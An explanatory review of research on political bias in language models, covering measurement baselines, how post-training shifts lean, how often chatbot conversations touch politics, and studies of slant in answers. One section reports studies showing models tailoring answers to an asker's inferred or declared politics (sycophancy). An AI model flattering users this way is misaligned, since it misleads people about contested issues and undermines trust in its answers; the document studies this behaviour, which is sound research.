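# How far political bias in language models reaches typical users

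## What does it mean for political bias to reach a user?

Political bias in language models is the tendency of systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to favour one side of politics in the text they produce. Researchers have looked for it for several years, mostly by giving models questionnaires written for voters, and most have found answers somewhat left of centre. Barmettler (2026) notes in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* that the result holds across dozens of models and many countries. But few people give a chatbot a political questionnaire. They ask for help with homework or a work email, and the bias reaches them only if several further steps all occur.

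### From a trained model to a product

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build one in stages. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but can only continue text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by showing it examples of good answers, then adjusting it towards the kind of answer that people prefer. A company can also fine-tune a finished model, which usually means training it further on the company's own small dataset.

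In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The base model continued "Medicare for All would", about a plan for universal health coverage, with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". It took no consistent side and wrote in whatever partisan voice the opening words suggested. The post-trained version described the health plan in neutral terms, called abortion a complex subject and set out arguments for and against.

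Most users never deal with a bare model. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content filters. A product's operator can also write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user types anything. Other firms build their own products on the same models through an API (a programming interface), so a shop's customer-service assistant may run on a model from OpenAI or Google. Most researchers also use the API, and they often test a model without the search, memory and system prompt that shape what a ChatGPT user reads.

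### Biased compared with what?

A model's *lean* is the average political direction of its answers across many questions. *Slant* is one-sidedness in a particular answer, through what it asserts, stresses or leaves out. A model with a left lean can still answer a given question evenly, and a model whose answers average out at the centre may give one-sided answers in both directions. Slant is *uninstructed* when nobody has told the model to take a side, and *instructed* when a developer, operator or experimenter has.

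All of these terms imply a comparison with some baseline, and the common baselines conflict. In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate and the truth, but Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) object in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* that political neutrality has no agreed definition from which to measure a gap. They prefer to drop the word "bias" and report where a model's stated positions fall among those of voters, legislators and judges. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no neutral point exists, since moderate views are also a political position and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. They still think a developer can come closer to neutrality.

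Suppose a user asks whether tariffs help the American economy, and a chatbot replies that they mostly do not, because the evidence shows that they raise prices and do more harm than good. Whether this answer counts as biased depends on the baseline. If the baseline is factual accuracy, the answer passes as long as it reports the evidence correctly. If the baseline is equal space for both sides, it fails, because it contains no argument for tariffs. If the baseline is the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side, the result depends on what that voter thinks of tariffs this year. The LessWrong essay *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* points out that before Donald Trump most Republicans proudly cited the evidence against tariffs. A scorer who goes by party lines would now mark the reply as left-leaning, but might once have marked it as conservative.

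Comparing models with the median voter at least gives a numerical measure of bias. Aldahoul and colleagues placed 43 models on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. The median American voter sits near 0.30. Across all model-issue combinations, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. This puts the models far from the American public, but it is less clear that it puts them far from neutrality. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) remark in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that nobody has argued that the spread of public opinion is itself neutral. The same answers would also score differently against the median voter in Sweden.

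Equal space looks simpler, and the Washington Post used a version of it in 2026, sorting short answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side 43% of the time. However, the Post had limited answers to 30 words, and when the test was rerun for the LessWrong essay, much of GPT-5.5's left-only share turned out to come from the format and the choice of questions. That share was about 80% under the Post's conditions, 62% without the word limit and 34% without any of the Post's instructions. It fell to 15.8% when the rerun also left out questions on which one of the two positions had little support even in its own party.

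Checking whether an answer covers both sides can also miss slant. In the same rerun, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left-leaning arguments, though most of them presented the other side's arguments properly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes responses that avoid detectable bias by saying almost nothing of substance, and it scores helpfulness separately to catch them. Giving both sides equal space can also mislead readers when one side's case is much weaker, a problem that Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism".

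Judging answers by their accuracy avoids that problem but covers fewer questions. It works for whether the climate is warming, but not for whether a country should tax carbon. The tariff question also stops being purely factual once the user asks whether the United States *should* raise tariffs, because the answer then depends partly on how much a cheaper washing machine matters compared with a job in a steelworks.

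Stray and colleagues propose approval from both sides as a baseline for such disputes. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the approval that an answer gets from people on each side of an issue. They exclude any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. The neutral answer is the remaining one with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. They tested this with 7,434 Americans on 20 contested issues. Answers with a short paragraph for each side did best most often. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average, and readers approved of them only slightly less than of answers that took their own side. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama pleased liberals more than conservatives, while Grok's did not. Harrison (2025) reports Stanford research that also relies on users' perceptions. People overwhelmingly saw a left slant in popular models,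 and a small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral. The obvious worry about using approval as a measure is that both sides might approve of something false.

Probably no single rule can determine whether an answer is biased. The evaluation in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) applies separate standards to factual questions, loaded questions, "should" questions and requests to argue a side, and even then its conclusion is only "approximate neutrality". Any figure for the share of biased answers should therefore be reported with its baseline.

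### What post-training does to the lean

Aldahoul and colleagues also tested at which stage of training the lean appears. They put policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 editions of the Cooperative Election Study, a large American voter survey, to the base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each version answered the questions five times with "support" listed first and five times with "oppose" first. They then placed each version's most common answers on a left–right scale derived from the human respondents. On the 2022 scale, strong Democrats averaged about −3.1 and strong Republicans about +4.2.

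The base models scored near the centre, within about a point of people who identify with neither party, except for Llama on the 2022 questions, where it scored −1.73. The post-trained versions were all further left. They scored around −2.75 on the 2022 questions, close to the average strong Democrat, and the 2024 results were similar. On the 2022 questions, Qwen moved furthest, by 3.4 points, and Llama least, by 1.0. The base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the post-trained models answered about as consistently as committed partisans.

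That near-even mix may reflect balanced positions or hardly any positions at all, because a base model has not learned to follow instructions, so the word "centre" calls for some caution. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of OLMo, an open model, answered "no" to all 1,222 survey questions. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever option came first, and they checked that the other three gave mostly the same answers in either order. But a model that answered "support" to everything would pass that check and could still score in the middle.

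Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) trace the lean back to pre-training in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They studied OLMo 3, whose developers publish both the model and its training data, using 239 statements from European voting guides. The base model already leaned the same way as its post-trained versions, but less strongly. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.7 to 1 in the pre-training data and by between 4 and 6 to 1 in the post-training data, which contained less political content overall. So post-training may amplify an existing lean as much as create one. Aldahoul and colleagues allow for this, writing that the alignment step introduced the lean or "substantially amplified" it.

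Tam found that post-training made Llama's survey answers more left-wing but made a smaller Llama's open-ended text more balanced. Tam attributes the difference to the surveys' forced-choice format. A model that has to pick "support" or "oppose" cannot give arguments on both sides, and its pick may be a poor guide to what it writes when it has room. One small model and 84 prompts cannot prove this for today's chatbots, but they are enough to show that political lean on a questionnaire can differ from slant in ordinary prose.

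### Must an aligned model lean left?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a harmless and honest model must lean left. Developers align their models, meaning that they train them to behave well, usually by aiming to make them helpful, harmless and honest. To make a model harmless, they teach it to avoid hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment, which are concerns that progressives put first. Conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and the sacred, which the developers' guidelines do not mention. Training for honesty also produces a left lean, because a truthful model follows expert consensus on matters such as climate and vaccines, and people on the far right reject that consensus more often. Hagendorff concludes that critics who want the lean removed are in effect asking for worse behaviour.

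Some evidence supports the part about honesty. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) trained reward models, which grade candidate answers during post-training, on truthfulness datasets with openly political material removed. The reward models scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones in 11 of 12 cases. Ordinary reward models also leaned left, so training on truthfulness is not the only possible cause. The Post's test offers a different kind of support. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, although that count comes from the same 30-word format.

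The weak point in Hagendorff's argument is the claim that models must lean left. Hagendorff himself says developers have not considered loyalty or authority as aims, so the lean results from their choices, and they could choose differently. A model can also be harmless and honest without taking a side on a tax rate. The tariff example also shows that the party contradicted by the evidence can change. Hagendorff concedes that many of the studies reporting a left lean have poor methods, and relies on the number of them that agree. But their agreement is weaker evidence if they share a flaw, such as the forced choice.

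Barmettler tested whether the lean carries over to concrete decisions. On a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, leading models agreed most with the parties of the left. Barmettler then gave them the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referenda and told them to vote. Most models' votes were closest to the positions of the centre party, Die Mitte, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. Grok and Mistral voted no on more than 80% of the referenda, whichever side had proposed the change, a pattern that a left–right score cannot show. The comparison covered only eight models, but both tests forced a choice, so that format alone cannot explain why their results differ.

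Writing tasks give a similar result. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write essays, posts and other texts on 107 Swedish policy proposals before the 2026 election, producing 148,302 responses. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but none was significantly closer to one party than to another after correction for multiple comparisons. Grok differed most from the rest on topics such as migration and crime. These results are compatible with a mild left lean but hard to reconcile with a strong one that alignment makes unavoidable.

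### From a lean to an effect

For a model's lean to affect someone, four things have to happen in turn. Politics must come up in what the person asks for. The answer must be slanted. The person must see the slanted part. And it must change something, whether an opinion, a vote or a text that goes out under the person's own name. Roughly:

share of uses with an effect = P(political) × P(slanted, if political) × P(seen, if slanted) × P(changes something, if seen)

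If any one of these factors is close to zero, so is the product. The formula leaves out a lot. It treats an effect as either present or absent, although opinions can shift by different amounts. It also describes an average user, and someone who talks politics with a chatbot every evening is far from average.

A questionnaire score measures only the first step in this chain, which way a model tends to lean when a researcher raises politics and insists on an answer. It doesn't measure how often users raise politics, and the Swiss and Llama results suggest that it is an unreliable guide to how slanted the answers would be if they did. Whether the user sees the slant depends on the product around the model and on the kind of slant, because readers notice a loaded phrase far more easily than a missing argument.

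The score by itself doesn't show whether a model changes anyone's mind. Aldahoul and colleagues criticise earlier research for conflating the views a model expresses with the influence it has, and their own persuasion trial detected no effect from models that nobody had told to take a side. A model that scores at the centre on every questionnaire can still have a strong effect, because an operator can tell it to take a side in the system prompt, and the product's users will then get slanted answers.

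## How much of everyday chatbot use is about politics?

A slanted political answer can only reach someone who has brought up politics or something close to it. Researchers estimate how often that happens from surveys or from usage logs, which are records of real conversations. They use the logs to calculate the *political share*, the percentage of conversations or messages that concern politics under a stated definition. In most logs, this share is between 0.5% and 4%, while in most American polls from 2026, between 8% and 21% of people say they use chatbots for politics or plan to. Both can be right, because someone who asks one political question among two hundred others counts fully in a poll but barely raises the political share in a log.

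### What people do with chatbots

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's own records of ChatGPT, which is probably the most widely used chatbot. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending it 18 billion messages a week, more than five times as many messages as a year earlier. The study took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, and a language model sorted the messages into 24 categories so that no researcher had to read them.

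Nearly 80% of the messages fell into three groups. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health tips, made up about 29%. Writing and seeking information each made up about 24% by mid-2025. Tutoring alone accounted for 10% of all messages, computer programming for 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work.

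None of the 24 categories is politics. A question about what a bill would change was probably counted under "specific info", a student's essay on gun control under tutoring or editing, and a letter to a senator under personal writing. The study therefore shows what most people want from ChatGPT, but not how much of their use is political. It also leaves out business accounts, users under 18, people who had not logged in, and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

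Google's data are less detailed than Anthropic's and have a similar gap. The company's ATLAS report on Gemini use shows people getting help with taxes and local licences, but according to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis from the Free Systems newsletter, the report's categories are too broad to identify political uses.

### Half a percent of Claude conversations

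The Anthropic Economic Index is a public dataset about how people use Claude. Anthropic samples real conversations, removes identifying details and labels each conversation by its main topic, the kind of output Claude produced, the month and the user's location. It publishes only totals, and only for groups large enough to protect users' privacy. The Free Systems analysis used the data on American conversations from April and May 2026.

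Politics and public record made up about 0.5% of conversations, ranking 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing and just behind photo editing. The top four topics were business operations, homework, promotional writing and starting a business. Each made up more than 3.5% of conversations, at least seven times the share for politics.

People who raised politics mostly wanted information. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, compared with less than a fifth of the others. More than 20% produced an analysis or summary, compared with about 5% of the others. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Little of the political traffic on Claude comes from voters who want help choosing a candidate, like those described in news stories such as NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026).

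The 3% figure is a weaker guide to possible influence than it seems. An explanation of two candidates' records can favour one of them without recommending either, and a reader may be less on guard against it. The explanations could therefore be slanted even though the figure rules out Claude spending much of its time telling Americans how to vote.

### What a primary election adds

The same analysis tested whether elections increase political use of chatbots. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May, and Anthropic had published enough data on eight of them. In those eight, the political share of use rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May.

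That rise alone proves little, since something in the national news could have raised the share everywhere. The analysis therefore compared the eight states with 22 others whose primaries came later, a method known as difference-in-differences:

effect = (May share − April share in the eight states) − (May share − April share in the 22 states)

The share in the 22 states barely moved. If national news had caused the rise, the rise should have appeared in both groups, and the subtraction would have removed it. The estimated effect was about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%.

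The method assumes that without the primaries both groups would have changed by the same amount. With only eight states, the rise in politics could also be due to chance. Two checks ease these concerns. Related topics that a primary shouldn't affect, such as geopolitics and personal finance, showed no similar rise in the eight states. By the same calculation, only two of the 210 topics with usable data rose more than politics did. A topic picked at random would rank in the top three about 1.4% of the time.

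The true effect may be somewhat larger, because Google searches for "primary election" were already high in the eight states in April, so the April figure already included some of the extra interest. Even so, a 20% rise from such a low base means about one more political conversation in every thousand. The share of conversations about taxes fell by twice as much, from 0.34% to 0.14%, after the April filing deadline.

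General elections draw many more voters than primaries. Oregon had the highest turnout of the May states and the largest rise in political conversations, and the analysis used it to project that about 0.7% of conversations nationally would be political in November 2026. This is a guess from one state, but it indicates the rough scale.

### Four million public conversations

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) used a much broader definition of politics and found a larger share. The study covers 4.30 million conversations from three public collections. WildChat, the largest, has 3.18 million conversations from people who used free chatbots running on OpenAI's models and agreed to have their conversations released. LMSYS-Chat has about 991,000 conversations from 2023, mostly from a site where people compare models. ShareChat has about 129,000 conversations that users of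 ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity made public through share links.

Zu counted a message as political if it concerned public power or the business of government. This included elections, parties, courts, taxes, welfare, immigration, war and diplomacy, as well as practical tasks such as drafting a complaint to an agency or translating an official notice. Office politics and fictional politics did not count. A conversation was political if at least one of the user's messages was.

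By this definition, 3.3% of conversations in WildChat, 3.9% in LMSYS-Chat and 18.7% in ShareChat were political. Across all three combined, the figure was 3.9%.

**How accurate the labels are.** A small model first set aside messages with no plausible political content, and GPT-4.1-mini then labelled the rest. To check the labels, Zu compared them with human judgments on 3,000 messages. The procedure caught 92% of the messages that the human coders considered political (its recall), but only 77% of the messages it labelled political were political in the coders' view (its precision). So it overcounts. If those rates held across the collections, a rough correction would be:

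true share ≈ measured share × precision ÷ recall = 3.9% × 0.77 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 3.3%

The correction is approximate, because the 3,000 messages were chosen to include many doubtful cases, so error rates on ordinary traffic may differ. The check also covered single messages rather than whole conversations. But the correction suggests that labelling errors alone don't explain why Zu's figure is several times higher than the one for Claude.

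Politics came up more often in longer conversations. In WildChat, it appeared in 2.6% of conversations with one user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more. The share rose from 2.9% to 14.3% in LMSYS-Chat and from 16.3% to 28.7% in ShareChat. Zu takes this as a sign that people use chatbots to work through political problems, such as writing an appeal letter that needs several drafts.

Longer conversations may count as political more often simply because they contain more messages, and one political message is enough to qualify. If each message had an independent 2.6% chance of being political, about 25% of eleven-message conversations would qualify, twice the share that Zu found. The higher share among longer conversations is therefore not evidence that a larger proportion of their messages are political.

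Zu sorted 248,935 political messages by purpose. Of these, 64.7% sought information or explanation, 13.0% were for writing and editing, and 11.8% were for work on existing documents, such as summaries and translations. Opinion and argument made up 9.4%, and everything else, including campaigning and help with public agencies, just over 1%. These are shares of messages, so they are not directly comparable with the 3% of Claude conversations that ended in advice. But both datasets suggest that when people use chatbots for politics, they mostly want to learn about it rather than argue about it.

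Opinion and argument remain a small share even under a narrower definition. When Zu excluded government services, document processing and civic or legal help, where few people express opinions, the share rose only to 11.6%.

Elections were the main topic of 4.8% of WildChat's political conversations, or about 0.16% of all its conversations. Policy and legislation accounted for about 18.7% of the political conversations, and government services for another 18.7%. A model's bias on tax or immigration would therefore have more chances to appear than a bias towards a particular candidate.

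WildChat also includes users' approximate locations. The political share was 2.3% in North America, 4.0% in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, 4.7% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 5.8% in Sub-Saharan Africa, the highest of any region. It was higher in authoritarian countries (4.0%) than in democratic ones (3.1%).

Zu suggests that people may turn to a chatbot where reliable political information is scarce or censored. Another possibility is that where few people use AI, those who do are unusually educated or interested in politics, whereas North Americans use it for so many other things that politics makes up a smaller share of their use. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

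The Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the presidential election on 6 November 2024. Zu compared WildChat conversations from just before and just after the announcement, assuming that nothing else changed abruptly at that moment. The share of conversations about politics jumped by 3.9 percentage points among American users and by 1.0 point among users elsewhere. The share of political conversations in which users took a position rose by 8.5 points among Americans, with no clear change among users abroad.

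The size of the jump in political conversations depended on how Zu counted them, so the 3.9-point figure is less certain than the fact that their share rose. Still, the jump is larger than North America's average share of 2.3%. Politics can come up far more often on a few days than an average over months or years suggests, and those are also days when people have strong views.

### Why the estimates differ

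| Source | Conversations | What counts as political | Political share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* | Claude, United States, April–May 2026 | Main topic is politics or public record | 0.5% |
| Zu | WildChat, North America, 2023–2025 | Any user message about public affairs | 2.3% |
| Zu | WildChat, all countries, 2023–2025 | Any user message about public affairs | 3.3% |
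| Zu | LMSYS-Chat, 2023 | Any user message about public affairs | 3.9% |
| Zu | ShareChat, 2023–2025 | Any user message about public affairs | 18.7% |

The highest figure, from ShareChat, is the least representative of private use. People share conversations they think others will find interesting or useful, and they are more likely to think that of a political argument than of a spreadsheet formula. Opinion and argument made up 25% of ShareChat's political messages, compared with 9.4% of those across all three collections.

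For American users, the closest comparison is between 0.5% on Claude and 2.3% in WildChat. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Anthropic classifies taxes and geopolitics separately from politics, while Zu counts both as politics. Taxes alone made up 0.34% of Claude conversations in April. Anthropic also gives each conversation one main topic, so a homework conversation with one essay question about immigration may count as homework, whereas Zu's rule would count it as political.

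The users also differ. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey conducted in February, 44% of American adults said they used ChatGPT and 6% said they used Claude. The most common topics in Claude conversations suggest that many of its users come for business or study. WildChat's users had found a free public chatbot and agreed to let others read what they typed, which may have put off people with private questions.

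A reasonable estimate is therefore that about 0.5% to 2.5% of an American's private chatbot conversations in an ordinary month are political. The low end fits conversations mainly about politics, and the high end includes any that touch on government. This small share is the first factor in how much a model's political lean affects users, but it could still amount to many messages. If ChatGPT's messages had the same political share as Claude's conversations, 0.5% of its 18 billion weekly messages would be 90 million. This is only an illustration, because it applies a share from one product to another and from conversations to messages.

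### Counting people instead of conversations

Polls give higher numbers. In a Pew survey of 5,273 American adults in mid-October 2026, three weeks before the midterm elections, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). A regional news report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), adds that this was 15% of chatbot users, and that the share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults.

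These figures are much higher than the political share in the logs, even though elections are a narrower subject than politics. Both can be true if the political conversations are spread across many users. Suppose 100 people each have 50 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 25 of the 5,000 conversations, or 0.5%, are about politics. If 25 different people had one each, 25% of users talked about politics that month, but if one person had all 25, only 1% did. The logs would look the same in both cases unless they recorded who had each conversation.

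Even if few conversations are about politics, a large share of regular users can have at least one over time. If every conversation had a 0.5% chance of being about politics, someone with 50 conversations a month would have a 22% chance of at least one political conversation in a month and a 95% chance in a year. The true figures would be lower because some people are more interested in politics than others.

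The Pew survey counts people while the Claude data counts conversations, which may help explain why their figures for advice differ. In the survey, 40% of the people who used chatbots for election information had asked for suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, while 3% of political conversations on Claude ended in advice. Someone who asks for such help once and looks up candidates' positions ten times counts towards the 40%, even though most of that person's conversations contain no advice. Because 8% of adults used chatbots for election information, the 40% amounts to about 3% of all adults. More common purposes were finding out candidates' positions on issues (76%) and checking claims from elsewhere (71%). The percentages for chatbot users come from 427 people, with a margin of error of 5.7 points.

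Other polls from 2026 ask about different things:

- *voters are using ai to fact check* reports that 9% of voters had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter.
- Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* expects 15% of voters to seek information from chatbots for the autumn elections.
- An AP-NORC poll from October found that 21% of adults had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, or planned to.

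The last two figures include intentions, which people don't always act on. Pew asked only about current use, which may explain part of the gap between 8% and 21%. AP-NORC also asked about "AI" rather than chatbots, and some respondents may have been thinking of the summaries in search results.

Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) is an outlier. About 56% of its 1,000 respondents said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves up to 44% who did so at least occasionally. Pew found that only 49% of adults used chatbots at all, so the two surveys together would mean that about nine in ten chatbot users had used one for politics. More likely, the surveys reached different kinds of people, or a scale starting at "never" led to the inclusion of people who had done it only once or twice.

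Pew's questions about news suggest how much such a scale can affect the results. In February 2026 it asked chatbot users whether they ever used chatbots to get news, and those who said yes made up 13% of all adults. In August it asked how often people got news from chatbots. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 3% said often, 12% sometimes and 20% rarely, or 35% in total. Growth over six months can't explain the difference, because the same scale had already given 25% in 2025. Many people who have got news from a chatbot once or twice apparently choose "rarely" on a scale but answer "no" to a yes-or-no question.

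Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which 7% of adults relied on AI tools a great deal or a fair amount for news and information. Haner found that just 1% named chatbots as their preferred way to get news. Most people who use a chatbot for politics probably use other sources too, so they could notice what it leaves out.

All of these numbers leave out some people who read political text from a language model. In *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, Eddy (2026) reports that 77% of American adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. A voter who looks up a ballot measure on Google may read one without opening a chatbot.

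## How slanted are the answers to political questions that people really ask?

Most early measurements of political bias came from questionnaires. Later studies came closer to ordinary use by taking prompts from logged conversations or having members of the public judge the answers. Nearly all the American ones find a tilt to the left, but their estimates of its size range from slight to overwhelming.

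### The Political Compass

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree, with no neutral option. The site then places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found twelve studies that had given language models the test. Ten of them had made it a *forced-choice test* by adding an instruction to pick one of the options.

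Röttger and colleagues then tested ten models of that period without the extra instruction to choose an option. Three of the four GPT models never picked one, and the fourth did so once. Even the most compliant model, from the French company Mistral, failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 of these unusable answers, 63% gave arguments for both sides, 22% argued for one side and 6% refused outright. Such answers are much closer to what a user would have read than forced answers are. A forced-choice test discards them and scores the answers models give when pressed to choose, in some prompts with the plea "or I will lose my job".

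The forced answers also depended on trivial differences in wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Its answers reversed in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and a small Mistral model's did on 14. Rewording the question could move a model's overall score by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording.

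Röttger and colleagues then asked the same two models for blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance. On roughly one statement in three, the models had mostly agreed in the questionnaire but mostly disagreed in their writing. At least two-thirds of the reversals on economic statements moved the model to the right. The questionnaire therefore made these two models look further left on economics than their writing did, although the writing task also forced them to take a side.

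Current models' answers change less when the prompt is reworded. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their survey prompt in several ways and compared each model's new answers with its original ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Among the 33 models that usually gave an answer, kappa averaged about 0.7 for the rewordings and stayed above 0.6 when the prompt asked for an answer "as an LLM". This addresses much of the complaint about wording, but not the one about the forced format.

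### The presumed auditor

A multiple-choice question about politics gives the model a clue about who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tests whether models adapt to that clue. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they seem to want to hear.

They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass and two sets of questions from Pew surveys, and varied only what the prompt said about the asker. For the larger Pew set, they compared the models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 questions that divide the parties most, the models came closer to the Democrats 70–77% of the time when the prompt said nothing about the asker. When it opened with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", that share fell to 14–43%,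 depending on the model. A matching opening from a progressive Democrat raised it to 85–93%.

The conservative opening moved the models eight times as far as the progressive one, measured by average distance from the human answers. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since a model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further left. But Törnberg and Schimmel also suspect that the plain prompt already implies an asker who wants liberal answers. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer this person wanted to hear on 30 highly partisan questions, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a declared progressive and 19% for a declared conservative.

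The swing after a conservative opening is good evidence that a questionnaire score is not a fixed property of a model. There is weaker evidence that the lean exists because models presume an academic is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel also tried openings from people with no stated politics. A student doing civics homework got practically the same answers as the plain prompt. A retiree filling in a postal survey got answers slightly further right, but the shift was only about 7% of the shift for the conservative Republican on the same questions. If the lean were mostly deference to academics, the retiree should have made a bigger difference. These data can't rule out that the models may treat retirees as wanting liberal answers too.

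The words "as a conservative Republican" may also work as an instruction to answer in a conservative voice, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. Either way, a user who never mentions a party will probably get an answer close to the default. Someone whose chatbot has stored their political views is more like the declared partisans.

### What readers think of the answers

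In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had members of the public rate models' answers instead of using a questionnaire. The three political scientists, from Dartmouth and Stanford, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, according to Harrison (2025) in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. The topics included transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. Just over 10,000 Americans then compared anonymised answers in pairs and rated their slant, making about 18 ratings each. The researchers also asked the raters what else they would ask a model, and added some of those questions to the study.

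On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder slant in the models of seven. Republicans might object to any answer that isn't conservative, so the Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of a slant. Democrats have no obvious reason to call an answer left-leaning unless it is noticeably left of balanced.

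Respondents saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, and on average they couldn't tell Google's or DeepSeek's from neutral. Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises its models as unbiased, had the second-strongest left slant. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), one widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics.

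Harrison gives an example of the answers respondents were reacting to. When asked whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba gave an answer that included the claims that abolition "promotes fairness" and shows that human life is always valuable. The answer left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter murder. Every claim in it could be true, but these omissions make it slanted. However, the question invites a verdict, and a user who asked how the death penalty works would probably have got a more balanced answer.

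The researchers then told the models to take a neutral stance. A Google model's answer to the same question set out strong arguments on both sides and said that the states remain divided. Respondents found such answers less slanted and better in quality. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans. According to Marginal Revolution, Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. The models could evidently write balanced answers but had not done so by default. Any company building a product on such a model could add a similar instruction to its system prompt.

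Perceptions are an imperfect measure, as Westwood, Grimmer and Hall acknowledge, because people may see a plain statement of fact as slanted. Their results also describe models from early 2025 or earlier, which newer ones have replaced.

### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In the most widely discussed test of 2026, which the Washington Post published in June, ChatGPT gave only the left-leaning side 80% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43% of the time. The Decoder adds that xAI's Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones.

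The first objection in the essay that reran the test is to the word limit, and it clearly holds. Under the Post's conditions, Claude's left-only share in the rerun was 38%, close to the Post's 43%. It fell to 16.7% without the word limit and to 9.3% without any of the Post's instructions. Thirty words is about two sentences, which leaves little room for a second side. A short answer can still show which argument a model puts first, which is a fair way to measure its lean, and somebody who reads only the opening lines of a reply may be closer to the Post's conditions than the critics allow. But short answers are a poor guide to the full answers that chatbots normally write.

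Another of the Post's instructions told the models not to give "the essay" a title. In the rerun, the word "essay" alone seemed to make answers more one-sided, presumably because many essays argue for a position. The difference was within the margin of error, but it fits the sensitivity to wording that Röttger and colleagues had found two years earlier.

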